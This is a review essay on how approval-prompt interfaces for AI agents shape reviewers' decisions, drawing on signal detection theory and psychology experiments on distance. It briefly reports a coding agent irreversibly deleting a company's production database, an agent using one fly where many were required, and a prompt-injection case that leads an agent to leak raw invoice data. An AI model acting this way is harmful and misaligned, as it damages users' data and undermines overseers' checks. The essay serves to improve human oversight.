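# How abstraction in oversight interfaces shifts human approval of AI actions

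## What a reviewer is shown before approving an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, changing files or sending messages. In most agents, a large language model picks the next step and ordinary software performs it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives a similar definition. Because an agent can delete a database or pay an invoice, developers commonly make it stop before a risky step until a person allows or refuses it. The screen that shows this request is the approval prompt, and the person who responds is the reviewer.

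Before approving an agent's action, reviewers usually see a command, a log, a summary or a dashboard figure rather than the action's concrete consequences, meaning what it changes in the world and for whom. These displays are produced by abstraction, which here means replacing what an action does with a shorter or more general description. Do they make reviewers more willing to approve an action than they would be if they saw its consequences, and if so, how? Much of the relevant research predates AI agents and comes from psychology, computer security and the study of drone crews.

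### From the effect to the yes or no

An agent acts through software by making tool calls. Each call is one action, such as deleting a file or sending text to an address, and consists of a tool's name and its inputs. Many products connect models to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Under this standard, every tool has a name and a list of the inputs it accepts, and may also have a description of what it does.

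Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its database of 96,000 customers. The agent proposes to delete the records of the 4,120 customers who have not logged in for two years. Of these customers, 37 are still waiting for refunds, and the company keeps their payment details nowhere else. The interface could show a reviewer this proposal in any of five forms.

| Display | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
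| Command | `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2024-12-01';` |
| Log entry | `14:02:51 run_sql; table: customers; rows matched: 4120; status: awaiting approval` |
| One-line summary | Tidy up inactive customer records |
| Dashboard figure | Clean-up: 4,120 records (4.3% of database) |
| Statement of consequences | This permanently deletes the records of 4,120 customers. 37 of them are waiting for refunds, and the company will lose the details it needs to pay them. |

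The description of an agent's action goes through several steps before a reviewer decides whether to approve it. The model first writes its intended action as a tool call. The software around the agent records that call in the action log, which lists tool calls in time order. A language model, sometimes the one that runs the agent, may then condense the log into a sentence. The interface's designer has already decided how much of the description fits on the screen.

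A further difficulty is that a pending action's effects do not exist yet, so somebody has to work them out in advance. The command in the table does not contain the number 4,120. To get it, software must run the condition against the database, and to get the 37 it must then compare the result with a list of open refunds. If no program makes that second comparison, a later summary cannot include the 37 people, however careful it is.

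Under the protocol's specification, applications should ask users to confirm sensitive operations, log tool use, and show a tool's inputs before calling it. The specification has no matching recommendation for showing the tool's effects. Developers can also mark a tool as destructive, which often triggers an approval prompt. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent selects a deletion tool, and a dialog lists the files before the tool runs. These marks help determine whether a reviewer sees a prompt, but according to the same March post, no client displayed them as context in the prompt itself.

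Agents take some actions without showing them to a reviewer. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and most of them prompted often. But the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave them no way to set permissions for that browser. These products change from month to month, so these details may already be out of date. Still, users cannot assume that the prompts they see cover every action worth asking about.

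### Five operations that abstraction can involve

The five displays in the table differ in length and in how they convey the facts about the deletion. Those facts can be altered in up to five ways before they reach the reviewer.

One problem is that a prompt can omit facts the reviewer needs. The summary "Tidy up inactive customer records" leaves out the number of records, the permanence of the change and the refunds. Even a prompt that describes its own step accurately can omit the fact that matters, because that fact may lie several steps back. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request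 looks acceptable because the tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but it doesn't show where the file's contents came from, which is what makes sending it a violation.

Adding up cases works differently. The dashboard's total of 4,120 is correct, but it doesn't show that it includes the 37, who make up less than one per cent of it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh report a real case from a computational biology laboratory. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. The agent used only one fly. That fly's speed happened to be close to the true mean, so the answer fell within tolerance and passed. The team found the fault only when it went back over how the agent had reached the number, because the average alone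 didn't show how many flies it came from.

Rewording changes how an action sounds but leaves every fact in place. "Delete 4,120 inactive customers" and "clean up 4,120 inactive customers" refer to the same rows and the same outcome, and a reviewer who asks what "clean up" means will be told that it means deleting them.

A display can also be accurate without mentioning the people affected. Anyone who knows the database can work out that "37 rows with refund status open" means 37 people are waiting for their money, but reviewers may not do so in the few seconds they give a prompt.

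The last operation is delay. A report at the end of the run could name all 37 customers and the sum owed to each, but it would be useless to them unless somebody could still undo the deletion. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes this delay as normal in agent work, where users receive the output after the agent has made all the underlying decisions without them. The paper presents Pista, a spreadsheet agent that divides its work into steps the user can inspect and change along the way. In a 16-participant comparison with a baseline agent, taking part in the steps affected both the results and how well people understood the task.

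In practice, these operations occur together. The dashboard figure omits the refunds, adds up the cases and drops any mention of the people. If reviewers approved more deletions when shown the dashboard than when shown the statement of consequences, a researcher could not tell from that result alone which operation caused the difference.

### Detail and consequences are different dimensions

The five displays differ in how fully they specify the action and in how closely they describe its consequences. Arranging them on a single scale, from the concrete raw command to the abstract dashboard, conflates the two. The `DELETE` command includes everything the database needs to carry it out, but a reviewer could not learn from it that the company owes anyone money. The statement of consequences omits the table name and the exact condition, so nobody could execute it, but it describes what will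 happen far more closely than the other four displays do.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post for the hosting company Railway, reproduces the command, a short web request containing the word `volumeDelete` and the identifier of a storage volume. Anyone reading the command could see that it would delete something, but not what the volume held or what would happen to the backups. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the single call erased the database together with its volume-level backups and led to a 30-hour outage.

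Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware quoted the company's explanation that `volumeDelete` took effect immediately when called through the API, with no way to undo it, while the same action in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. A reviewer would have needed to know Railway's rules to see that the consequences depended on the route. The company has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions.

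More detail does not reliably help, either. Passi and Singh describe a run of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a quiz question about which two US presidential birthplaces lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer it, and the log came to 7,230 words. Everything was in there. Hossain and colleagues built their experiment around this problem: one group of reviewers saw a complete log in time order, and another saw the same facts with the relevant ones joined into a single statement of what the pending action would do. (The second group approved fewer harmful requests, though the difference was statistically uncertain.)

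A display that leaves out nearly everything an agent did can also be a good test of its work. In the same laboratory, an agent had to label when a walking fly's legs were on the ground and when they were in the air. The lead researcher checked such work with a plot of two lines, one for the left front leg and one for the right. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the lines failed to alternate, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot is a good way to check whether the analysis describes a walking fly, but it doesn't reveal when the agent has shifted every label by one video frame. This error happens when the agent moves data between programming languages that count from zero and from one.

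Statements of consequences are also abstractions, so they leave things out. Somebody chose to mention the refunds and might have mentioned tax records or a pending lawsuit instead. If the agent had typed the wrong year in its condition, a database administrator might well notice the mistake in the raw command, but someone reading only the statement could not. A statement of consequences helps a reviewer judge whether an outcome is acceptable, but a more detailed view may be better for checking whether the agent wrote the command correctly.

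### How people oversee agents now

Approval prompts are one part of oversight, which begins before the agent runs and continues after it stops. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. Before a run, these developers set limits and worked out a plan with the agent. Afterwards they reviewed the code. They seldom watched the agent work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

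A year later, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 50.5% said they constrain the agent in advance, 69.2% that they interrupt or redirect it during the run, and 52.3% that they check the result at the end; 40.2% also said they let it run with little active monitoring. The 69.2% figure does not necessarily contradict the earlier interviews, since people can step in when something seems off without watching steadily. Both studies rely on self-reports. The laboratory's researchers followed the earlier pattern, leaving the agents alone and examining outputs and logs afterwards.

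How people use the displays matters as much as when they see them. In the survey, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim, 31.8% look at the file named in the request, and 20.6% approve by default. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers who assumed the agent's plan accurately described what it had done. "I just look at the plan," one of them said. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. A developer with these habits might approve a plan to "remove inactive customers" and never look at the query that determines who counts as inactive.

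None of this settles whether abstraction makes people more permissive. A raw technical command can make people more cautious. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 23.4% would never let an agent delete anything. Such a reviewer might refuse the raw `DELETE` but approve the same deletion when it is described calmly. The survey also found that 42.1% sometimes skim or skip the agent's reasoning because they are short of time, tired or faced with too much of it. A short summary may therefore inform people better than a full record they do not read.

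Refusing is also not always the better decision. In the customer database, 4,083 of the 4,120 deletions harm nobody, so the sensible reply is to block the other 37 and approve the rest. A reviewer who learns about the refunds and then refuses every clean-up is stricter, but no better at telling harmful deletions from harmless ones.

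## How to measure whether an interface makes reviewers more permissive

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each handle 1,000 requests from an agent, 20 of which are harmful. Ana rejects 18 harmful requests and 12 harmless ones. Ben rejects 2 harmful requests and 28 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, so their approval rates don't show that Ana let 2 harmful actions through while Ben let through 18.

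This doesn't show in the overall rate because 98% of the requests are harmless. Counting correct decisions helps only a little. Ana is right 98.6% of the time and Ben 95.4%, but someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time, more often than Ben.

It is better to measure approval of harmful and harmless requests separately. The unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful or forbidden actions a reviewer approves, is 10% for Ana and 90% for Ben. The legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless, permitted actions a reviewer approves, is 98.8% for Ana and 97.1% for Ben. Hossain and colleagues report both rates in their study of four approval interfaces.

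### Sensitivity and criterion

If the unsafe approval rate rises, reviewers may have become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or they may have become more willing to approve actions in general. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, jury decisions, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among its uses. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it for people who check AI outputs, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to monitoring AI systems.

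In this theory, every request arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Harmful requests arouse more on average, but the amount varies, so a harmless deletion can look alarming and a harmful email can look routine. The reviewer rejects a request when suspicion passes a threshold. In the simplest version, the suspicion levels for harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to the reviewer's threshold.

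Nobody can observe the curves directly, but a reviewer's rejections show where the threshold cuts each of them. Let H be the share of harmful actions the reviewer rejects and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

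c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell harmful from harmless at all. A c of 0 means no leaning either way, and a higher c means a more permissive reviewer. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of c.)

For Ana, H is 18/20, or 0.90, and F is 12/980, or 0.012. Their z values are 1.28 and −2.25, so d′ is 1.28 + 2.25 = 3.53 and c is −½(1.28 − 2.25) = 0.48. For Ben, H is 0.10 and F is 28/980, or 0.029. Their z values are −1.28 and −1.90, so d′ is 0.62 and c is 1.59.

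| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Unsafe approval rate | 10% | 90% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.53 | 0.62 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.48 | 1.59 |

Suppose a new display raises Ana's unsafe approval rate from 10% to 50%. If only her criterion has moved, her d′ is still 3.53 and she now rejects almost no harmless requests. If only her sensitivity has dropped, her c is still 0.48, but her d′ has fallen to 0.97 and she now rejects about 163 of the 980 harmless requests. A display could have both effects at once.

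The remedy depends on whether reviewers have lost sensitivity or raised their criterion. Reviewers who have lost sensitivity need facts the display left out, or help connecting the facts it gave them. Those whose criterion has risen can still tell actions they should approve from ones they should refuse, but they demand more evidence before refusing, so clearer instructions or different incentives may be enough. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in criterion, and remedies designed for that would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity.

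Two recent experiments found shifts in criterion that an accuracy score alone would have hidden or misrepresented. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. People who saw its recommendation needed less evidence before they said the theme was there, with c between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than in the group without AI. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but with only 20 judgements per person, the experiment could have missed a small difference in d′. Participants who knew more about the subject had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

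The other experiment, from *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. The evidence stayed the same while the account of how an assistant had reached its recommendation became more elaborate. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the models rejected more correct work (c went from −0.94 to −1.58). Their ability to tell correct work from incorrect did not decline (d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68). They caught nearly every error under all conditions, so there was little room for detection to improve. The experiment shows that a more detailed display can make a language model reviewer stricter without making it noticeably more discerning.

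### When a higher criterion is better

A more permissive reviewer is not necessarily a worse one. How readily someone should approve depends on how common harmful requests are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, describe how to calculate the best criterion for a decision-maker with imperfect evidence. If correct decisions cost nothing, the calculation comes down to:

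best c = ln(β) / d′

β = (number of harmless requests ÷ number of harmful requests) × (cost of a wrong rejection ÷ cost of a wrong approval)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Ana and Ben each receive 980 harmless requests and 20 harmful ones, a ratio of 49 to 1. Suppose a wrong rejection wastes $10 of staff time and a wrong approval does $80 of damage. Then β is 49 × 10/80, or about 6.1, and ln β is 1.81. Ana's best criterion is 1.81/3.53 = 0.51, close to her actual 0.48. Ben's is 1.81/0.62 = 2.92, so he should approve even more than he does. His 28 needless refusals cost $280, and the 2 harmful actions he stopped would have cost $160, so the company would have saved $120 if he had approved everything.

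If a wrong approval costs $10,000 instead, Ana's best criterion drops to −0.85, and she would refuse about 180 harmless requests to catch practically all the harmful ones. Ben's drops to −4.86, so he would refuse effectively everything.

The formula also includes sensitivity, so a display can make reviewers more permissive by leaving them less well informed. When harm is rare and fairly minor, a reviewer who learns little from a prompt does best to rely on the odds and approve. A researcher who looked only at the higher criterion might blame carelessness, even though these reviewers were responding sensibly to a poor display.

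People usually adjust less than would be optimal under the formula. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which correctly identifying a high tone earned four times as much as correctly identifying a low one. The best criterion was −0.4, but the comparison group, people without clinically significant anxiety or low mood, averaged −0.13. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports a similar shortfall in all its conditions. If approvers behave similarly, they will be too strict where harm is rare and minor, and an interface that raised their criterion could improve their decisions. They will already be too permissive where harm is very severe.

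### What a fair test needs

To test fairly whether the way an interface presents facts affects approvals, researchers need an evidence-matched comparison, which gives two groups of reviewers the same facts in different forms. If one group instead reads "Tidy up inactive customer records" and the other reads that 37 people are waiting for refunds, a gap in approvals might come entirely from the missing facts. To measure the effect of leaving facts out, researchers need another comparison in which the facts differ on purpose.

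A test also needs actions known to be harmful, which in practice means planting them. In everyday use, an organisation may never find out which approved actions did damage, and then it can count approvals but not mistakes. Someone must also decide what counts as harmful. Langer and colleagues make this point about unfair outputs, which reviewers can detect only relative to a chosen standard of fairness. Similarly, company policy determines whether an agent may send a customer's address to a courier. If participants have not seen the policy, the test will record a reasonable difference of opinion as a missed harm.

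The test also has to include harmless requests. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes a memory test that contains only faces the participant has seen before. A participant who says "yes" to every face gets a perfect score, whether they have an excellent memory or none at all. Similarly, a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests.

The proportion of problematic actions in a study matters because people respond to how often they expect to find a problem. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were harmful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), each participant dealt with 18 actions, of which 7 overstepped what the agent should do and 11 were necessary for its task. These rates are presumably far higher than in ordinary work. *Intrinsic motivation and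 false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early visual search experiment in which cutting the frequency of targets from 50% to 1% raised the share that people missed from 7% to 30%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from students who looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote among seven students did worse than a single student.

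Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that researchers have usually attributed such misses to a shift in criterion. But in several studies they describe, people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Without feedback, this shift disappeared or reversed. People who approve an agent's actions often don't find out whether they were right, so it is hard to say how far the figures from visual search apply to them. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers a rival explanation, that people disengage from a task when targets are rare. If so, telling reviewers to be stricter would do little for those who have stopped paying attention.

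A study with a realistic proportion of harmful requests needs many reviews. If 2% of requests are harmful, a reviewer must review 1,000 requests to see 20 harmful ones, and even then the result is imprecise. Ana's 18 rejections out of 20 are compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A study in which half the requests are harmful can still compare the sensitivity of reviewers who use different displays, but its unsafe approval rates are probably lower than those the same displays would produce at work.

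Planting harmful requests in a live system can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images came with feedback on the correct answer. The rest had none, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of feedback images that showed cancerous cells from 20% to 50%, participants also missed fewer cancerous cells in the images without feedback, and raised more false alarms. Reviewers who discover that their company plants many harmful requests might become stricter about all requests, including the real ones.

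Stakes affect the result too. Volunteers in an unpaid study, such as the one by Hossain and colleagues, lose nothing by approving a harmful transfer or refusing a harmless one, whereas a refusal at work may hold up a task that somebody needs done. It is hard to predict which missing penalty has the larger effect, so a test without stakes could err in either direction. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. Researchers cannot let participants cause real damage, but they can pay them for good decisions and deduct money for both kinds of mistake. They can then calculate the best criterion and measure how far each display moves people from it.

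Decision times help explain why a display works. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people given a simple recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, while people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5. If a display improves decisions only because people spend longer on them, the benefit may disappear when they have many prompts to review and little time.

Confidence ratings can show whether reviewers are less confident when they are wrong. Qwen3-Next-80B, one of the models Chen and colleagues tested, gave an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it. A rule that sent low-confidence decisions to a second reviewer would have missed nearly all of those errors. Ratings can also be used to test the formulas' assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide, which Stanislaw and Todorov point out cannot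 be tested with yes-or-no answers. The assumption is doubtful for agents, whose harmful actions may range from a blatant deletion to a leak that takes several steps to trace. If it is false, a change in criterion can look like a change in sensitivity.

Finally, the analysis must account for who made each decision. Eighty people who make 12 decisions each produce 960 data points, but a cautious person tends to be cautious all 12 times, so treating the decisions as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. Pooling everyone's answers before calculating d′ causes a different error. If two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one is strict (c = −1) and the other is permissive (c = 1), their pooled answers give a d′ of only 1.28. An interface that only made reviewers differ more in how strict they were would therefore seem to have made them worse at telling harmful actions from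 harmless ones.

Calculating d′ separately for each person fails when someone rejects all 6 harmful requests, because H is then 1 and z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of requests, turning 6 out of 6 into 6.5 out of 7. Another option is a multilevel model, which estimates individual differences and the average effect of the display together. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for such models. The analysis also needs to account for differences between test requests, since an unusually deceptive one will fool many reviewers. Chen and colleagues analysed 4,551 judgements on only 19 tasks, so they grouped the judgements by task when calculating their margins of error.

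## Whether seeing the people affected changes the decision

In the customer database example, even the fullest display described the 37 customers waiting for refunds only in words, so the reviewer never saw or heard them. Ethicists have worried that this kind of distance makes it easier to harm people, especially for drone crews. Experiments have tested this using electric shocks, insects, medical advice and small sums of money. Most find that people show some restraint when the victim is present or visible, though the effect is uneven and has several possible explanations.

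### Milgram's electric shocks

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of learning. Each participant acted as a teacher and tested the memory of a learner, who was really an actor. An experimenter told the teacher to shock the learner for each mistake and to raise the voltage every time. The shocks were fake. Milgram counted how many teachers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

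Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment. Across four of them, with 40 participants each, he brought the learner steadily closer to the participant. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the counts against his handwritten data sheets.

| Position of the learner | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Next room, no cries | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Next room, audible screams | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
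| Same room as the teacher | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Same room, with the teacher holding the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

Hearing the learner scream made almost no difference. Most of the drop in obedience, 22.5 points, came when he moved from the next room into the teacher's room. With so few people, that result is compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 1 to 44 points. The version in which the teacher had to press the learner's hand to a shock plate also changed the task, since doing that is more unpleasant than pressing a switch.

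Haslam and colleagues then combined 21 of the versions, with 740 participants, and estimated the influence of 14 features at once. Teachers obeyed less when the learner was closer, even after allowing for the other features. They also obeyed less when the learner was a friend or relative. Only 3 of 20 teachers went to 450 volts in that version, although the learner sat in the next room as usual. So people may hold back from harming someone they can't see if they know the person. Obedience did not detectably change in three versions where the learner mentioned heart trouble at the start, but this was a weak test of whether extra facts reduce obedience, because he already complained about his heart in the standard script.

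Milgram's data have serious problems. He ran the versions one after another over ten months, so they may have differed in ways other than the learner's position. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often pressed teachers harder than the published script allowed. Many participants also suspected that the shocks were fake. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) describes an analysis of 656 questionnaires that participants filled in afterwards. 56% of these participants had refused to continue at some point, and those who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to refuse.

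Some obedient teachers may have tried to excuse themselves afterwards by claiming they had doubted the man was suffering. But if the doubts were genuine, teachers in the proximity series who sat beside him may have refused more often than those in another room because they had better evidence that the harm was real. In that case, a written description that reviewers trusted might restrain them as well as seeing the people affected would.

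In *Obedience to authority as a function of the physical proximity*, Doliński and Grzyb (2024) addressed the lack of random assignment by randomly assigning 160 people to four arrangements, with the learner and the experimenter each either in the participant's room or elsewhere. For ethical reasons, they stopped at the tenth command, at 150 volts. According to SWPS University's *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience*, 57 of 80 participants (71%) obeyed every command with the learner in the room, compared with 70 of 80 when he was elsewhere. The experimenter's presence increased obedience by a roughly similar amount. The learner's presence therefore seems to reduce obedience, but most participants in the same room as him still obeyed every command.

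### Insects and patients at the other end of a video link

A reviewer of agent actions is unlikely to be in the same room as the people affected. At best, an interface could show those people on a screen, and two experiments tested something close to that.

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues told 317 students that they were testing a machine for grinding up ladybirds, according to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. Each student received ten ladybirds in clear capsules and was told to kill at least two and allowed to kill all ten. The machine was a convincing fake, and no ladybirds died. Some students sat two feet from it. The rest operated it from another room while watching and listening over a video link, and the researchers told half of this group that the machine was on the other side of the country.

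Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybirds than those using the video link. Among those using the link, believing that the machine was thousands of miles away made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance. A live picture with sound evidently did not restore all the restraint of being in the room, but how much it did restore is unknown because no group went without a picture. The university's own account, CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), adds that participants who killed more reported fewer negative emotions afterwards. Killing may have dulled their feelings, or the students with the fewest qualms may have killed the most.

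In *Making Decisions From a Distance*, Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish (2015) used decisions that look more like ordinary work. Participants advised a young woman on two medical choices, either across a table or by video call. She was in fact a member of the research team. For an abdominal problem, she could have a painless treatment with a 20–25% chance that the problem would return, or a very painful one with almost no chance of that. For an allergy, she could add a drug with an 85% chance of giving her two more years without symptoms and a 15% chance of giving her two fewer.

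Video made no overall difference to either recommendation. The researchers found an effect only among people who define themselves largely through their relationships with others (an "interdependent self-construal").

| Recommendation | Interdependent, face to face | Interdependent, video | Independent, face to face | Independent, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful treatment | 44% | 91% | 91% | 84% |
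| Risky drug | 66% | 100% | 66% | 47% |

The team recruited 74 people but analysed only 46, after dropping those who suspected that the patient was an actor or failed an attention check. That leaves about a dozen people in each column, so one or two different answers would have changed the percentages a good deal. The difference between personality types is worth testing again, but the evidence for it is weak. At most, the experiment suggests that any effect of video on this kind of decision varies between people.

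Inattention does not explain the result. People on video calls reported putting more effort into assessing the woman's situation than people who met her in person, and they spent a similar share of the time looking at her. However, interdependent participants on video reported less feeling during the conversation than those who met her.

### Blurred faces

Blurring a face is a cleaner test of whether seeing someone matters than moving a victim to another room, which changes many things at once. Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, ran three such studies with about 200 people in each. In each round, participants split $2 between themselves and a new partner, and one of their decisions paid out real money.

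In the first study, some participants saw clear photographs of all their partners and others saw only blurred ones. Those who saw blurred faces gave about 14 cents less per round. In the second, each participant saw both kinds, and the gap grew to about 29 cents. Contrast may explain part of the increase, since a blurred face stands out more after a series of clear ones. In the third study, participants had a 30-second video call with each partner, and software blurred some of the faces as they moved. Participants gave the blurred partners about 17 cents less. Across the three studies, blurring increased selfishness by roughly 15%.

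These studies come closer than the others to an evidence-matched comparison, because a face reveals little about how much someone needs a dollar and everything else about the decision stayed the same. Disbelief is also a poor explanation for the third study's result, because participants had just been on a call with the person who would receive the money.

The same participants also played a second game, in which they split $2 between a partner and the World Food Programme and could keep nothing for themselves. Blurring made no difference in the first study, increased gifts to the charity in the second and reduced them in the third. Köbis and colleagues write that they have no convincing explanation. Hiding a face had a consistent effect only when participants could profit at the other person's expense. Reviewers of agent actions are in a situation between those of the two games. They seldom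 gain money by approving, but they gain a finished task and have one fewer prompt to deal with.

### Construal level theory

Psychologists usually explain the link between distance and abstraction with construal level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed.

The theory begins with psychological distance. An event can be remote in space or time, happen to someone unlike oneself, or be unlikely to happen at all. According to the theory, all four kinds of distance work in the same way.

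People picture distant events more abstractly than near ones. They think about an action's purpose and leave out how to carry it out. This is supposed to be useful because general features change less than details do. Someone who imagines locking a door next year may not know which door or key, but can be fairly sure the purpose will be to keep the house secure.

Finally, the abstract picture affects judgement. People who think abstractly give more weight to general values and aims, and less to particular circumstances.

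If this is right, a reviewer asked to approve a deletion affecting strangers abroad might think of it as "database maintenance" and judge it on those terms. Explaining why abstract displays make people permissive would also require the reverse effect, in which the words "database maintenance" make the strangers feel further away.

Hundreds of experiments have tested the theory, and a 2015 review of them found that distance had a medium-sized effect on abstraction. But most of the studies were small. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla et al., 2025) tested the second step with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Participants read a list of everyday activities and chose either a concrete or an abstract description of each, such as "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house" for "locking a door". The researchers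 varied how distant the activities were and counted the abstract choices.

The table gives the results as d, the difference between the distant and close groups, measured in standard deviations. (This is not d′, the measure of sensitivity.) The theory predicts positive values.

| Kind of distance | Close version | Distant version | Original study | Multilab test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
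| Space | A new home nearby | A new home in a far-off city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | A friend's move that is 95% likely | A friend's move that is 5% likely | None | 0.03 |
| Social | A similar person | A dissimilar person | None | −0.27 |

Only the result for time was both positive and statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect was about a third of one extra abstract choice out of 19. A new study would need almost 5,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small, and the original study had 32.

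The result for social distance was the opposite of what was predicted, apparently because of a flaw in the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer, and participants chose nicer descriptions for people who resembled them. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this (d = 0.006).

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory, argues that the test was flawed because many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the language they read, some translations lost the original meaning, and the distance instructions were weak or confusing. It also reports a reanalysis and a new replication that both found an effect of time.

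The data from Calderon and colleagues address some of these objections. About 17% of participants failed a question about the instructions. Excluding them did not change the estimate for time, but it could no longer be distinguished from zero. Effects did not vary detectably between countries or languages. The questionnaire was sensitive enough to detect a large difference (d = 1.42) in an earlier test that directly asked people to think abstractly or concretely. The objection about weak instructions is harder to settle. Raters judged the distances to be clearly different, but they had done a different version of the experiment, so their ratings don't show how distant the activities felt to the people who chose the descriptions.

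Distance in time probably has a small effect on how abstractly people think, and the effect may be larger with better materials. The multilab test gives little reason to expect any effect from the other three kinds of distance.

### Distance and moral judgement

The theory predicts that people will judge distant wrongs more harshly, because it holds that distance makes them think more about principles and less about circumstances. This contradicts the expectation that distance makes people more permissive. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported the predicted effect in 2008. Their participants read about offences such as dusting with the national flag or eating a dead pet, along with mitigating details. Participants condemned the acts more when they took another person's point of view or when the acts were distant in time.

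Gong and Medin found the opposite in 2012. They put participants in an abstract or concrete frame of mind before showing them the stories, and those thinking concretely judged more harshly. They also repeated one of the earlier experiments on time and got the reverse result.

*Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (Žeželj and Jokić, 2014) reports four replications in Belgrade that used both teams' materials to try to resolve the conflict. Whether an act would happen tomorrow or next year had no reliable effect on how people judged it, for bad acts or good ones. But participants rated offences as more wrong when they took the viewpoint of someone they knew (3.91 out of 5) than when they took their own (3.47). This agrees with the 2008 study, but abstraction may not be the cause, since people may assume that their acquaintances are easier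 to shock.

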